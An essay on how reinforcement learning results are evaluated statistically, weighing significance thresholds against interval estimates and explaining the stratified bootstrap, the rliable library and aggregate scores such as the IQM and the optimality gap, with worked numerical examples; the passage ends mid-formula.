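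In 2019 the editors of a special issue of *The American Statistician* called on researchers to stop using the term "statistically significant". More than 800 scientists signed a comment in *Nature* by Amrhein, Greenland and McShane titled "Retire statistical significance", as Berner and Amrhein (2022) recount in *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing*. The signatures are weak evidence for the argument, because Hardwicke and Ioannidis (2019) found that organizers typically invited people to sign without sending them the full text. The comment is also less radical than its title, since its main demand, according to the British Pharmacological Society's *Rise up against statistical significance (probably)*, is that scientists stop using p-values or confidence intervals as a yes-or-no test of a hypothesis.

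### Two labels for a continuous measure

A p-value of 0.049 and one of 0.051 represent almost the same evidence. Carlin (2026), in *Tackling dichotomania (p<0.05) and other statistical diseases in pursuit of better science*, explains p-values by comparing them with runs of heads from a fair coin. A p-value of 0.05 is about as surprising as four or five heads in a row. The equivalent number of heads is $-\log_2 p$, which is 4.35 for a p-value of 0.049 and 4.29 for 0.051.

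Carlin describes a medical manuscript with a borderline result, a risk ratio of 1.05 with an interval from 1.00 to 1.10. A journal editor asked for a third decimal place, which changed the interval to 0.999 to 1.098 and gave p = 0.054. At the editor's insistence, the published paper stated that the result was not statistically significant.

The labels cause more trouble when readers compare them. Agarwal and colleagues studied algorithms for Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with two to three hours of play each. With five runs per game, their 95% interval for DrQ's gain over DER in median human-normalised score was 0.01 to 0.21, which excludes zero, so the gain was significant. SPR's gain over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs. SPR led DrQ by an average of 0.08 in the same paper, but someone who saw only the two verdicts might conclude that DrQ is better. McShane and colleagues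 quote Gelman and Stern's general warning that the difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant.

Defenders of yes-or-no verdicts can reply that any cutoff separates cases that are nearly alike, and that researchers can report the exact p-value alongside the verdict. Reporting the p-value restores the information the verdict leaves out, but it does not make the verdict more informative.

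### Nonsignificant results read as "no effect"

Agarwal and colleagues' main example is the comparison of SPR with DER. SPR's improvement was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more, so a researcher who stopped early and wrote that SPR does not improve on DER would have been wrong. With five runs, the comparison of SPR with DrQ gives an interval from −0.09 to 0.18, which is compatible with a loss, no difference, or a gain nearly as large as the biggest plausible gain of DrQ over DER.

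Carlin shows the same mistake in a medical trial of the drug simvastatin. Patients on the drug had an average of 12.6 days without a ventilator, compared with 11.5 on placebo, and the p-value was 0.21. The researchers concluded that the drug did not improve clinical outcomes. But they had designed the trial to detect a benefit of 2.6 days, and the 95% interval for the benefit ran from −0.6 to 2.8 days, so the data could not rule out a benefit of that size.

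Critics say that decades of warnings against this mistake have not worked, even though a test does not force anyone to make it. McShane and colleagues describe a study in which Gigerenzer gave people the result of a t-test and six false statements about its meaning. All 44 students, 35 of the 39 academics who did not teach statistics, and 24 of the 30 who did failed to recognize at least one statement as false. Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing researchers' degree of dichotomous thinking*, found that researchers' belief in an effect dropped sharply at a threshold more often with p-values than with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data.

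This part of the argument is strong, and it matters most for reinforcement learning, where studies with three or five runs usually have too little power to detect a moderate difference. It is a good reason to report an interval with every nonsignificant result. But abandoning tests might not stop researchers from making the mistake, since a reader can misread an interval that includes zero in the same way.

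### Trivial gains and hidden sizes

With enough data, a test can detect a difference too small to matter. Suppose two algorithms have the same run-to-run standard deviation. With $n$ runs each, the smallest observed gap that reaches significance is about $1.96\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations. This is 0.28 for 100 runs and 0.03 for 10,000 runs.

The objection is correct but matters little for a typical reinforcement learning paper, because with five runs only very large gaps are significant. Detecting a gap of 0.05 standard deviations with a power of 0.8 would take about 6,300 runs per algorithm. The objection becomes relevant for tasks that need little compute, where researchers can do thousands of runs. Agarwal and colleagues mention one evaluation procedure that calls for 1,000 to 10,000 runs per task.

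McShane and colleagues add that the null hypothesis of exactly zero difference is usually implausible. Two algorithms with different update rules will rarely have exactly the same average score, so rejecting this hypothesis only confirms what we already believed. A defender of significance testing can answer that the useful question is which algorithm is ahead. The interval from 0.01 to 0.21 answers this for DrQ and DER, but the interval from −0.09 to 0.18 includes zero, so it is unclear whether SPR or DrQ is ahead.

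A yes-or-no verdict also leaves out the size of the gain. "DrQ is significantly better than DER" would be equally true of a gain of 0.01, one hundredth of the gap between a random player and an average human, and of a gain of 0.21. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* compares a new method with a baseline on a series of navigation tasks. The new method raised average performance during training from 0.55 to 0.73 and forward transfer, a measure of how much earlier tasks speed up learning on later ones, from 0.23 to 0.54. Both gains have p = 0.016, the smallest p-value the test can give with seven seeds, although the second is much larger.

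One remedy is to test against the smallest gain worth having instead of zero. The researcher sets this margin before running the experiment, then checks whether the whole interval lies above it. If the margin were 0.05, DrQ's gain over DER would fail, because the interval begins at 0.01. The data would show that DrQ is ahead but not that its lead is worth having.

### Why significant gains are too large

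When a study has few runs, a significant result tends to overstate the true difference. McShane and colleagues use this as an argument against letting a threshold decide which results get published. The size of the distortion is easy to work out for a t-test on bell-shaped scores with equal spread. With five runs per algorithm, the test statistic has 8 degrees of freedom and must exceed 2.31, so the observed gap must be larger than

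$$2.31 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}} \times s \approx 1.46\,s$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation estimated from the runs. Suppose the true gap is exactly 1 standard deviation. An experiment that estimates it accurately will find no significant difference. Only the experiments that happen to produce a gap above 1.46 estimated standard deviations will succeed, so any success overstates the gap in those units. Measured against the true standard deviation, about 96% of successes overstate it. The exceptions are experiments in which $s$ came out unusually low.

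| Runs per algorithm | Smallest significant gap (in estimated standard deviations) | Average gap in significant results (true gap = 1 standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.46 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 1.08 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 1.02 |

The distortion is much worse for small true gaps. If the true gap is 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment with five runs per algorithm gives a significant result about 6% of the time. The measured gaps in those significant results average about 1.35 standard deviations in size, more than six times the true gap, and about one in five favors the wrong algorithm.

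Exaggerated estimates also mislead researchers planning the next experiment, as noisy pilot studies do. A researcher who reads about a gap of 1.66 standard deviations and plans for a power of 0.8 will use six runs per algorithm. If the true gap is 1 standard deviation, that many runs would detect it only about a third of the time. A failure to replicate would then be weak evidence about whether the original algorithm is better.

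The exaggeration comes from filtering results by significance, not from calculating a p-value. If researchers published every comparison, the estimates would be right on average. Reporting intervals does not solve the problem if researchers still publish only significant results. When the true gap is 0.2 standard deviations and only significant five-run results are published, about 36% of the published 95% intervals contain the true gap. The remedy is to publish all results, whatever their p-values. McShane and colleagues would accept a paper with a p-value of 0.2 if the question is relevant and the interpretation accurate.

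### An interval that excludes zero is a significance test

The most direct reply to Agarwal and colleagues is that their replacement contains the thing it is meant to replace. Let $d$ be the observed gap, $SE$ its standard error and $t^*$ the threshold for significance at the 0.05 level. The 95% interval is $d \pm t^* SE$. For a positive $d$, the interval excludes zero when

$$d - t^*SE > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{d}{SE} > t^*$$

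The right-hand side is the condition for a significant t-test. *Choosing alpha post hoc* (2024) points out that the formulas for a test, a p-value and a confidence interval are often essentially the same. Checking whether an interval contains zero is therefore a test, with that test's error rates. For a percentile bootstrap interval on a single task, the check is the bootstrap test that Colas and colleagues found to give too many false positives with few runs.

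Agarwal and colleagues give yes-or-no verdicts themselves. They describe the improvement of SPR over DER as "not statistically significant" at 5 to 15 runs. They also define the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of another. They call a value above 0.5 significant if its interval excludes 0.5. McShane and colleagues had already rejected confidence intervals used "with a focus on whether or not they contain zero", for the same reasons that they reject p-values with a threshold.

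An interval still gives more information than a single test, because it shows the result of testing every possible gap. For DrQ and DER, the interval from 0.01 to 0.21 means that tests would reject a gain of zero or 0.25, but not a gain of 0.05 or 0.20. This advantage is lost if the reader checks only whether the interval contains zero, which seems to happen often in medicine. Carlin cites a survey of medical abstracts in which the share reporting confidence intervals rose from 0.5% in 1975 to 29% in 2021, yet 77% of the abstracts from 2015 to 2021 still used the language of significance.

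### Overlapping intervals

Readers of reinforcement learning papers often see a separate interval for each algorithm and judge the difference by whether the intervals overlap. This is a worse test than the one it replaces. Suppose two algorithms have mean scores of 10 and 13, each with a standard error of 1. Their 95% intervals are 8.04 to 11.96 and 11.04 to 14.96, which overlap. But the standard error of the difference is not 2. It is

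$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$$

The gap of 3 is 2.12 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. The 95% interval for the difference, 0.23 to 5.77, excludes zero.

Errors in two independent means partly cancel, so the standard error of their difference is less than the sum of their standard errors. When the two standard errors are equal, the 95% intervals stop overlapping only if the means differ by more than 3.92 standard errors of a single mean, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. Requiring the intervals to separate therefore implicitly lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006. An experiment with a power of 0.8 at the 0.05 level has a power of only about 0.5 under this rule.

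Plots that show the mean plus or minus one standard error lead to the opposite mistake. These bars separate when the gap between the means exceeds 2 standard errors of a single mean, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16. Two identical algorithms would therefore have separated bars about one time in six. How to read a gap depends on what the bars show, and many papers draw shaded bands around learning curves without making this clear.

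Agarwal and colleagues know about the problem and advise researchers to compute an interval for the difference when the separate intervals overlap, which is how they got the figures for DrQ, DER and SPR. They are less careful when they re-analyze published results on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks. There they cite "huge overlaps" between the intervals of most algorithms as part of their evidence that many reported improvements are spurious. Overlap alone can't support this conclusion, because intervals for the differences might have established some differences even where the separate intervals overlap. Their other evidence, that most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat, does not depend on overlap.

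### Choosing a method

Researchers have to pick an algorithm and companies have to deploy one, and defenders of thresholds argue that interval estimates don't settle these decisions. In 2019 Karen Kafadar, president of the American Statistical Association (ASA), convened a task force because of concern that readers might mistake that year's editorial for the association's policy. The *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (2021) concludes that p-values and significance tests, properly applied and interpreted, "are important tools that should not be abandoned", and that thresholds help "when actions are required".

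The two sides are closer on this point than their papers' titles suggest. The 2016 statement accepted that practical considerations often require yes-or-no decisions, and objected only to basing them on the p-value alone. The task force wants any threshold to reflect the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision. McShane and colleagues say the decision should be based directly on costs and benefits. Their example is a firm that sends a costly offer only to customers from whom it expects a profit, which sets a threshold on profit instead of on a p-value.

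A default threshold of 0.05 is a poor way to choose between algorithms. Suppose that SPR and DrQ cost the same to run, that switching between them is free, and that a user only wants the higher score. The best choice is then the algorithm with the higher estimated score, even if p is 0.4. Requiring significance would favor the older algorithm only because it is older. If the new algorithm needs twice the compute, the user has to weigh the likely gain against the extra cost, and a confidence interval for the gain helps with that. A significance test helps with neither decision unless someone has chosen its threshold with the costs in mind.

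### Keeping claims under control

A published claim that one algorithm is better differs from a private choice because other researchers will build on it. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo defends thresholds on this ground in *P-value thresholds: Forfeit at your peril* (2019). She argues that a claim has been tested only if some possible results would have counted against it. If researchers do not specify those results in advance, they can interpret any outcome as support. A threshold set before the experiment prevents this and limits how often the procedure will produce false claims. *Choosing alpha post hoc* notes that controlling the rate of false positives requires choosing a significance level.

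Tunç, Tunç and Lakens (2023), in *The epistemic and pragmatic function of dichotomous claims*, defend yes-or-no claims. In their view, a theory can be refuted only by statements that scientists provisionally accept as fact, and a continuous measure of evidence provides such a statement only when a rule turns it into one. A definite claim also gives other scientists something to dispute. On this account, "A beats B on this benchmark" is a provisional claim that a later experiment can overturn. Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, adds that retiring thresholds would leave decisions to confidence intervals and some ad hoc methods.

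McShane and colleagues answer that the threshold is less objective than it appears, because different tests can give different p-values for the same data and researchers make many other choices that affect the result. In the five-run comparison of DDPG variants, for example, the difference was significant under the bootstrap test but not under Welch's test. McShane and colleagues also argue that editors already judge papers one at a time on qualitative grounds and could continue to do so without a cutoff. The first point is a good reason to fix both the test and the threshold in advance. It is a weaker reason to have neither, because researchers have even more freedom to choose among analyses when nothing is fixed.

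Reinforcement learning provides some evidence for the defenders of significance testing. Critics in medicine were responding to a field saturated with significance tests, but Agarwal and colleagues report that most published comparisons in reinforcement learning use point estimates and ignore uncertainty. These papers still give yes-or-no verdicts, often by printing the highest mean in bold, and removing significance tests from the field would leave this cruder method in place. If two algorithms are identical, the new one will have the higher mean half the time, whereas a valid two-sided test at the 0.05 level would wrongly declare it the winner 2.5% of the time. With five runs each, the false winners in bold would also lead by half a standard deviation on average.

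The objections to yes-or-no verdicts are strongest when a verdict is reported alone, especially a nonsignificant one from a few runs. They are much weaker when researchers set the threshold and the smallest worthwhile gain in advance and report an interval for the difference alongside the test result. The interval's reliability depends on its coverage, which is how often intervals built the same way contain the true difference. With five runs per task, coverage depends on how researchers build the interval.

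## The case for interval estimates from a few runs

Agarwal and colleagues start from the limits on researchers' compute. If five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 GPU-days, fifty runs per game would take over 10,000. In *RLiable*, a post about the software that accompanies the paper, Agarwal and Castro (2021) conclude that it isn't feasible to reduce uncertainty by adding runs on benchmarks that need this much compute. They would keep the three to ten runs per task that papers already use, combine the scores from all tasks into one aggregate score, and report an interval for it.

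The cost argument does not apply to every benchmark. Tomilin and colleagues ran 20 seeds on each of their eight environments, for 500 million steps per run, in a simulator built for speed. The argument is strongest for full-length Atari and language-model training, where even ten runs can exceed a research group's budget.

### The Atari 100k study

To measure how much researchers can learn from a few runs, Agarwal and colleagues needed a benchmark they could run many times. Atari 100k limits each run to 100,000 steps, or 400,000 frames of game play, while the standard protocol uses 200 million frames. A hundred runs of Atari 100k therefore involve a fifth as much game play as one standard run.

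They trained five published algorithms (DER, OTR, CURL, DrQ and SPR) 100 times each on each of the 26 games, for 2,600 runs per algorithm. Each run's score was its average return over 100 test episodes after training. They then simulated small studies by drawing between 3 and 100 of these runs per game, with replacement, and computing the result a paper would have reported from them. Repeating the draw many times showed how much a published result depends on which runs the researchers happened to get.

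Most Atari 100k papers at the time averaged the runs on each game, usually three or five, and reported the median of the 26 averages. The study found that these medians varied widely from one sample of runs to another. The published medians were typically higher than the expected median for CURL, DrQ and SPR and lower for DER, although the CURL paper also used a different scoring method. OTR's published median was higher than DER's, but the 100-run data suggest that DER may be the better algorithm.

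Some of this error is bias, meaning the median from a few runs is wrong even when averaged over many studies. Suppose an algorithm always scores 0.2 on one game and 0.9 on another, and scores 0 or 0.6 with equal probability on a third. Its true averages are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, so the true median is 0.3. With one run per game, the median is 0.2 when the third game goes badly and 0.6 when it goes well, which averages 0.4. With two runs per game, the average falls to 0.35. The bias can also be downward. If the two steady games gave 0 and 0.35 instead, the true median would still be 0.3, but the one-run medians would average 0.175.

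The size and direction of the bias therefore depend on the algorithm, and comparing two algorithms does not cancel it. SPR's median differed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs per game, about 36% of its average lead of 0.08 over one variant of DrQ.

Agarwal and colleagues also computed the width of the 95% interval for the median at each number of runs. They found that 50 to 100 runs per game were needed, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. They also compared two sets of SPR runs after multiplying every score in one set by a fixed factor, so that they knew the true improvement. Using medians, they could reliably detect a 25% improvement with 25 runs per game and a 10% improvement with 100. When they left the scores unscaled, so that the true improvement was zero, deviations of 20% were still possible with 100 runs. This fits the 10% result only if the 20% describes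 the full spread, about 10% on either side of zero.

These numbers apply to the median, which is an unusually noisy summary. Detecting the same improvements took far fewer runs with the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of all scores, which is partly why Agarwal and colleagues recommend it. The study supports both using a steadier aggregate and reporting an interval around it, and the interval is useful whichever aggregate a paper reports.

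### The stratified bootstrap

The ideal way to find out how much an aggregate score varies would be to repeat the whole experiment thousands of times with new runs. The bootstrap imitates this by drawing from the scores already collected. "Stratified" means that it draws separately within each task. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, where $x_{m,n}$ is the normalised score of run $n$ on task $m$, the procedure is:

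1. For each task, draw $N$ scores with replacement from that task's $N$ scores. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Compute the aggregate score from the $M \times N$ scores drawn.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 thousands of times and keep every aggregate.
4. Sort the aggregates. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Suppose an algorithm has three runs on each of two tasks, and the aggregate is the mean of all six scores:

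| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Task B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The observed aggregate is 0.85. Suppose one resample randomly draws runs 2, 2 and 3 on task A and runs 1, 3 and 1 on task B. The scores are then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 for A and 1.0, 1.5 and 1.0 for B, so the resampled aggregate is 5.2/6, or about 0.87.

This example is small enough to list every possible outcome. Each task has 27 equally likely sequences of three draws, so the two tasks together have 27 × 27 = 729. The 95% interval cuts off 2.5% of these, about 18, at each end. It runs from 0.65, the 18th lowest aggregate, to 1.05, the 18th highest.

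Without stratification, the bootstrap would pool all six scores and draw six from the pool. It would pick unequal numbers from the two tasks 69% of the time, and an aggregate with four scores from task B would be high only because B has higher scores. Stratification keeps each task's share fixed, so the interval reflects run-to-run variation on these tasks. The interval does not describe how the algorithm would do on other tasks.

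With more tasks, there are too many outcomes to list, so researchers sample them at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) applies the procedure to 56 Atari games with three runs each. It draws 50,000 resamples of 168 scores each, so the ends of the interval are roughly the 1,250th lowest and 1,250th highest aggregates.

The number of resamples affects only how precisely the computer finds these percentiles. With 1,000 resamples, the value reported as the 2.5th percentile is typically off by about half a percentile point, and with 50,000 by less than a tenth. Resampling takes little compute compared with training, so there is no reason to use only a few resamples, but even a million would contain no more information about the algorithm than the original runs.

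Versions of the bootstrap differ in how they turn the resampled aggregates into an interval. Agarwal and colleagues compared some of them and recommend the percentile version described above. *PEARL* (2026) follows their advice on the IQM but uses the bias-corrected and accelerated version, which adjusts the percentiles for bias and skew. Agarwal and colleagues had found that version less effective with few runs.

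### What pooling buys

The bootstrap works poorly on one task with three runs because only 10 distinct resamples exist. Three draws can give one score three times (3 ways), one score twice and another once (6 ways), or each score once (1 way). The lowest possible mean comes from drawing the worst score three times, which has a 1 in 27 chance (3.7%). Since that is more than 2.5%, the lower end of a 95% percentile interval is the worst score, and the upper end is likewise the best score.

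A 95% percentile interval from three runs on one task is the range of the three scores, such as 0.2 to 0.9 for task A. If the score distribution is symmetric, all three scores fall on the same side of the true mean 25% of the time, so the interval misses the true mean that often instead of the intended 5%.

With ten possible resamples per task, 26 tasks give $10^{26}$ distinct resamples. The resampled aggregates then form a smooth distribution, and the 2.5th percentile no longer coincides with a single extreme draw. But every resample reuses the same 78 scores, so the number of resamples does not measure how much information the experiment provides.

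Pooling does bring two real gains. First, luck averages out across tasks. If every task has the same run-to-run standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the mean score over all tasks is

$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{MN}}$$

Averaging over tasks first reduces the standard error of the mean. With three runs per task, it is $0.58\,\sigma$ on one task and $0.11\,\sigma$ over 26 tasks, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs on a task. Second, averaging over tasks gives a better estimate of $\sigma$. Three runs on one task provide 2 degrees of freedom, so a correct 95% interval needs a multiplier of 4.30. With 26 equally noisy tasks there are 52 degrees of freedom, and the multiplier drops to 2.01, close to the 1.96 that the bootstrap implicitly uses.

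Pooling does not fix the bootstrap's other weakness, which is that its variance within each task is too small by a factor of $(N-1)/N$. For the mean score over 26 equally noisy tasks, the bootstrap interval is about 20% too narrow with three runs per task, 12% with five and 6% with ten. The shortfall is much larger with few tasks. In the two-task example, a t-distribution interval would run from about 0.48 to 1.22, nearly twice as wide as the bootstrap interval.

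The minimum number of runs is disputed. Agarwal and colleagues got good percentile intervals in their experiments with as few as ten runs per task, while *Position* puts the minimum at 100.

The gain from pooling also applies only to the aggregate. Tomilin and colleagues measured the half-width of the 95% interval on single tasks as a percentage of the mean score. Averaged over their tasks, it was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. If the eight tasks were equally noisy, three seeds per task would give an interval for their average with a half-width of about 14%, narrower than the 22% from five seeds on one task. But the interval for each task would still extend about 40% on either side of its mean. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) describes stratified bootstrap intervals as greatly reducing the trials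 needed per environment. This is true only when the question is how an algorithm performs across a suite, not in one environment.

*ANCHOR* (2026) presents a method that first trains an agent on recorded data and then continues with live practice. Over six tasks, the method's IQM success rate was 0.993, with an interval from 0.981 to 1.000. The best baseline had 0.944, with an interval from 0.879 to 0.972. The paper claims an improvement across the six tasks together and notes that this analysis does not establish a significant gain on each one.

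### An interval for the difference

To compare two algorithms, a researcher needs an interval for the difference between them, and the stratified bootstrap can produce one directly. In each round, the researcher resamples the runs of both algorithms within each task, computes both aggregates, and subtracts one from the other:

$$D^{*}_b = T\left(x^{*}_b\right) - T\left(y^{*}_b\right), \qquad b = 1, \dots, B$$

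Here $T$ is the aggregate, $x^{*}_b$ and $y^{*}_b$ are the two resampled sets of scores, and $B$ is the number of rounds. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences are the endpoints of the interval.

Suppose a second algorithm scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on task A and 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3 on task B. Its aggregate is 0.65, which is 0.20 below the first algorithm's. One resample of its runs might contain 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5 on task A and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 on task B, for an aggregate of 0.63. Subtracting this from the first algorithm's resampled aggregate of 0.87 gives a difference of 0.23. Repeating this many times gives an interval of about −0.05 to 0.46 for the difference. The six runs per algorithm are therefore compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage for the first algorithm to a lead more than twice the observed one. An accurate interval would be wider still because each task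 has only three runs.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends the same subtraction for comparing models on a suite of image tasks, and also uses the resamples to put intervals on each model's rank. But it resamples test images instead of training runs, so its intervals reflect chance in the choice of test images and do not show how much the results would change if the models were trained again.

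When both algorithms use the same seeds, a researcher can subtract the scores seed by seed and then resample the differences. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two algorithms' scores on the same seed, the variance of a difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(x - y) = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y$$

If two algorithms' scores have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5, pairing their runs by seed halves the variance of the estimated difference, which has the same effect as doubling the number of runs. Scores are correlated when the seed determines something that affects both algorithms, such as the layout of a maze. If the seed only sets each network's starting weights, the correlation may be near zero and pairing helps little.

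*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) points out that pairing can also change the estimate when the metric is the IQM. For example, suppose one algorithm scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four seeds, and the other scores 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on the same seeds. Their IQMs, each the average of the middle two scores, are 0.5 and 0.4, a difference of 0.10. The paired differences are −0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, and their IQM is 0.15. With plain means, both calculations give 0.10. A paper that reports an IQM difference should therefore state whether it subtracted the two IQMs or took the IQM of the paired differences.

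### The rliable library and its use

Agarwal and colleagues released their methods as a Python library, Google Research's *rliable*. The user supplies a table of normalised scores for each algorithm, with one row per run and one column per game. The user also chooses an aggregate and a number of resamples, and the library returns the aggregate with its stratified bootstrap interval. Its examples use 50,000 resamples for aggregate scores and 2,000 for the probability of improvement. It can also compute intervals at several points along a learning curve and draw the plots. Antonin Raffin, a robotics researcher, explains the method with diagrams in *Rliable* and describes basic support for the library in RL Baselines3 Zoo, a framework for training agents.

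The library needs the score of every run, but many papers publish only averages. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026), which evaluates a method for learning from recorded data, had individual scores for four algorithms but only per-task averages for two older baselines. To fit the library's format, it copied each of those averages into five slots. Resampling five identical numbers always gives the same mean, so the baselines' intervals would have had zero width, wrongly implying that their scores had no uncertainty. The paper left the intervals out. Agarwal and Castro ask authors to publish the results of all runs, and their team has released individual scores for four benchmarks so that others can compare new algorithms with old ones without retraining the old ones.

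The method is now used well beyond Atari. *ANCHOR* follows it closely, with 50,000 resamples for the IQM and 2,000 for the probability of improvement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses IQMs with stratified bootstrap intervals to measure how agents cope with modified Atari games. *SACHI* (2026) reports four aggregates with bootstrap intervals for teams of agents that learn together. *CIG* calls the IQM with stratified bootstrap intervals the "community accepted way" to obtain statistically significant results in reinforcement learning. That description treats the method as the kind of test that Agarwal and colleagues wanted to avoid.

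Research on language-model agents has also adapted the stratified bootstrap. *TRACER* (2026), which trains agents to decide how much of each tool's output to keep in memory, resamples within difficulty levels instead of games. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents that operate phone apps. Each app in its benchmark contains several scenarios, each scenario has many configurations, and the agent attempts each configuration several times. Its bootstrap keeps the set of apps fixed, as the stratified bootstrap keeps the set of games, but resamples the scenarios within each app as well as the attempts. Resampling only the attempts would make the interval too narrow, because it would ignore how much the result depends on which scenarios the benchmark happens to include.

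Some papers report IQMs and bootstrap intervals without the pooling across tasks that justifies them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) first compared five methods with three seeds, then trained six more seeds to check that the results were not noise. It computes a separate IQM for each of four environments by dropping the two best and two worst of the nine seeds and averaging the other five. Its 50,000 resamples come from only nine scores in each environment, so each interval has the weaknesses of a single-task bootstrap. The extra seeds improved the reliability of the comparison more than the choice of interval did.

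These examples show that the method has spread, but not what share of papers use it. The survey *World Models* (2026), which covers agents that learn to predict their environment, finds that many papers in its area still report means or medians without intervals, even though the 2021 paper is widely cited.

Castro, a coauthor of that paper, later compared DQN and Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), using five runs per game and IQMs with stratified bootstrap intervals. The ranking of the two algorithms depended heavily on which games he included. He still recommends confidence intervals, but he now advises researchers to rely less on aggregate scores and to analyze results game by game.

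## Summarising many tasks in one number or one curve

An interval shows how precisely researchers know an aggregate score, but not whether that score is a sensible summary of many tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues wrote, most papers summarized a suite by the mean or median of the per-task averages. Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), the optimality gap, the average probability of improvement, and a curve called the performance profile.

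### Why the mean and the median mislead

*Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2025) lists human-normalised scores for the 26 games of Atari 100k, averaged over four published agents that learn a model of each game. The scores range from 6.35 on Boxing and 5.33 on Krull to 0.03 on PrivateEye and 0.01 on Seaquest. The agents reach human level, a score of 1, on only ten games, but their mean score is 1.10. Boxing and Krull supply 41% of the total, and without them the mean is 0.70.

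Such outliers come from the normalisation, which divides by the gap between human and random play. In a game where humans score little more than a random player, a modest number of extra points becomes a huge normalised score. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) names Breakout, Boxing and Krull as games that inflate the mean on Atari 100k. The distortion can be worse with longer training, as on the full Atari benchmark, where two algorithms had normalised scores above 50 on James Bond. In a suite of 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds as much to the mean as human-level play on 50 games.

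The median has the opposite problem. With 26 games, it is the average of the 13th and 14th highest scores, here 0.75 and 0.59, which gives 0.67. It would still be 0.67 if the agents scored zero on the twelve lower games or doubled their scores on the twelve higher ones.

### Three aggregate scores on one table

The differences between the recommended aggregates are easiest to see on a small example. Suppose two algorithms, X and Y, each have three runs on four tasks:

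| Task | X, three runs | X, mean | Y, three runs | Y, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0, 6.0, 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.0, 1.2, 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 |

Task 1 is an outlier like Boxing. One of X's runs fails completely on task 2, and X barely learns task 4.

The IQM pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, drops the top and bottom quarters, and averages the rest. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, let $K = MN$ and sort the scores so that $x_{(1)}$ is the lowest. Then

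$$\text{IQM} = \frac{1}{K-2k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{K-k} x_{(j)}, \qquad k = \lfloor K/4 \rfloor$$

Each algorithm in the example has 12 scores, so $k = 3$. For X, removing the three lowest scores (0.0, 0.0, 0.1) and the three highest (4.0, 6.0, 8.0) leaves 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 1.2 and 1.5, which average 0.78. The same steps give 0.72 for Y. With 26 games and ten runs per game there are 260 scores, so the IQM leaves out the lowest 65 and the highest 65 and averages the other 130.

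The IQM depends on the size of many more scores than the median does. If every run in the Atari example scored its game's average, the IQM would be 0.64. If the scores on the twelve lowest-scoring games then fell to zero, the IQM would fall to 0.54, while the median would not change.

The optimality gap measures how far runs fall short of a target score $\gamma$, usually 1:

$$\text{OG}_\gamma = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(\gamma - x_{m,n},\, 0)$$

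A lower optimality gap is better. A run that reaches the target adds zero to the gap, no matter how far it exceeds the target. X's shortfalls add up to 1.0 on task 2, 1.2 on task 3 and 2.7 on task 4, so its gap is 4.9/12, or 0.41. Y's gap is 3.6/12, or 0.30. One minus the gap equals the mean with every score capped at 1, so outliers cannot dominate the gap as they can the mean.

A target of 1 is natural when 1 represents human-level play or the highest possible score. Otherwise, Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the optimality gap over a range of targets.

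The average probability of improvement is the chance that a run of X beats a run of Y on the same task, averaged over tasks:

$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N_x N_y}\sum_{i=1}^{N_x}\sum_{j=1}^{N_y} S(x_{m,i},\, y_{m,j})$$

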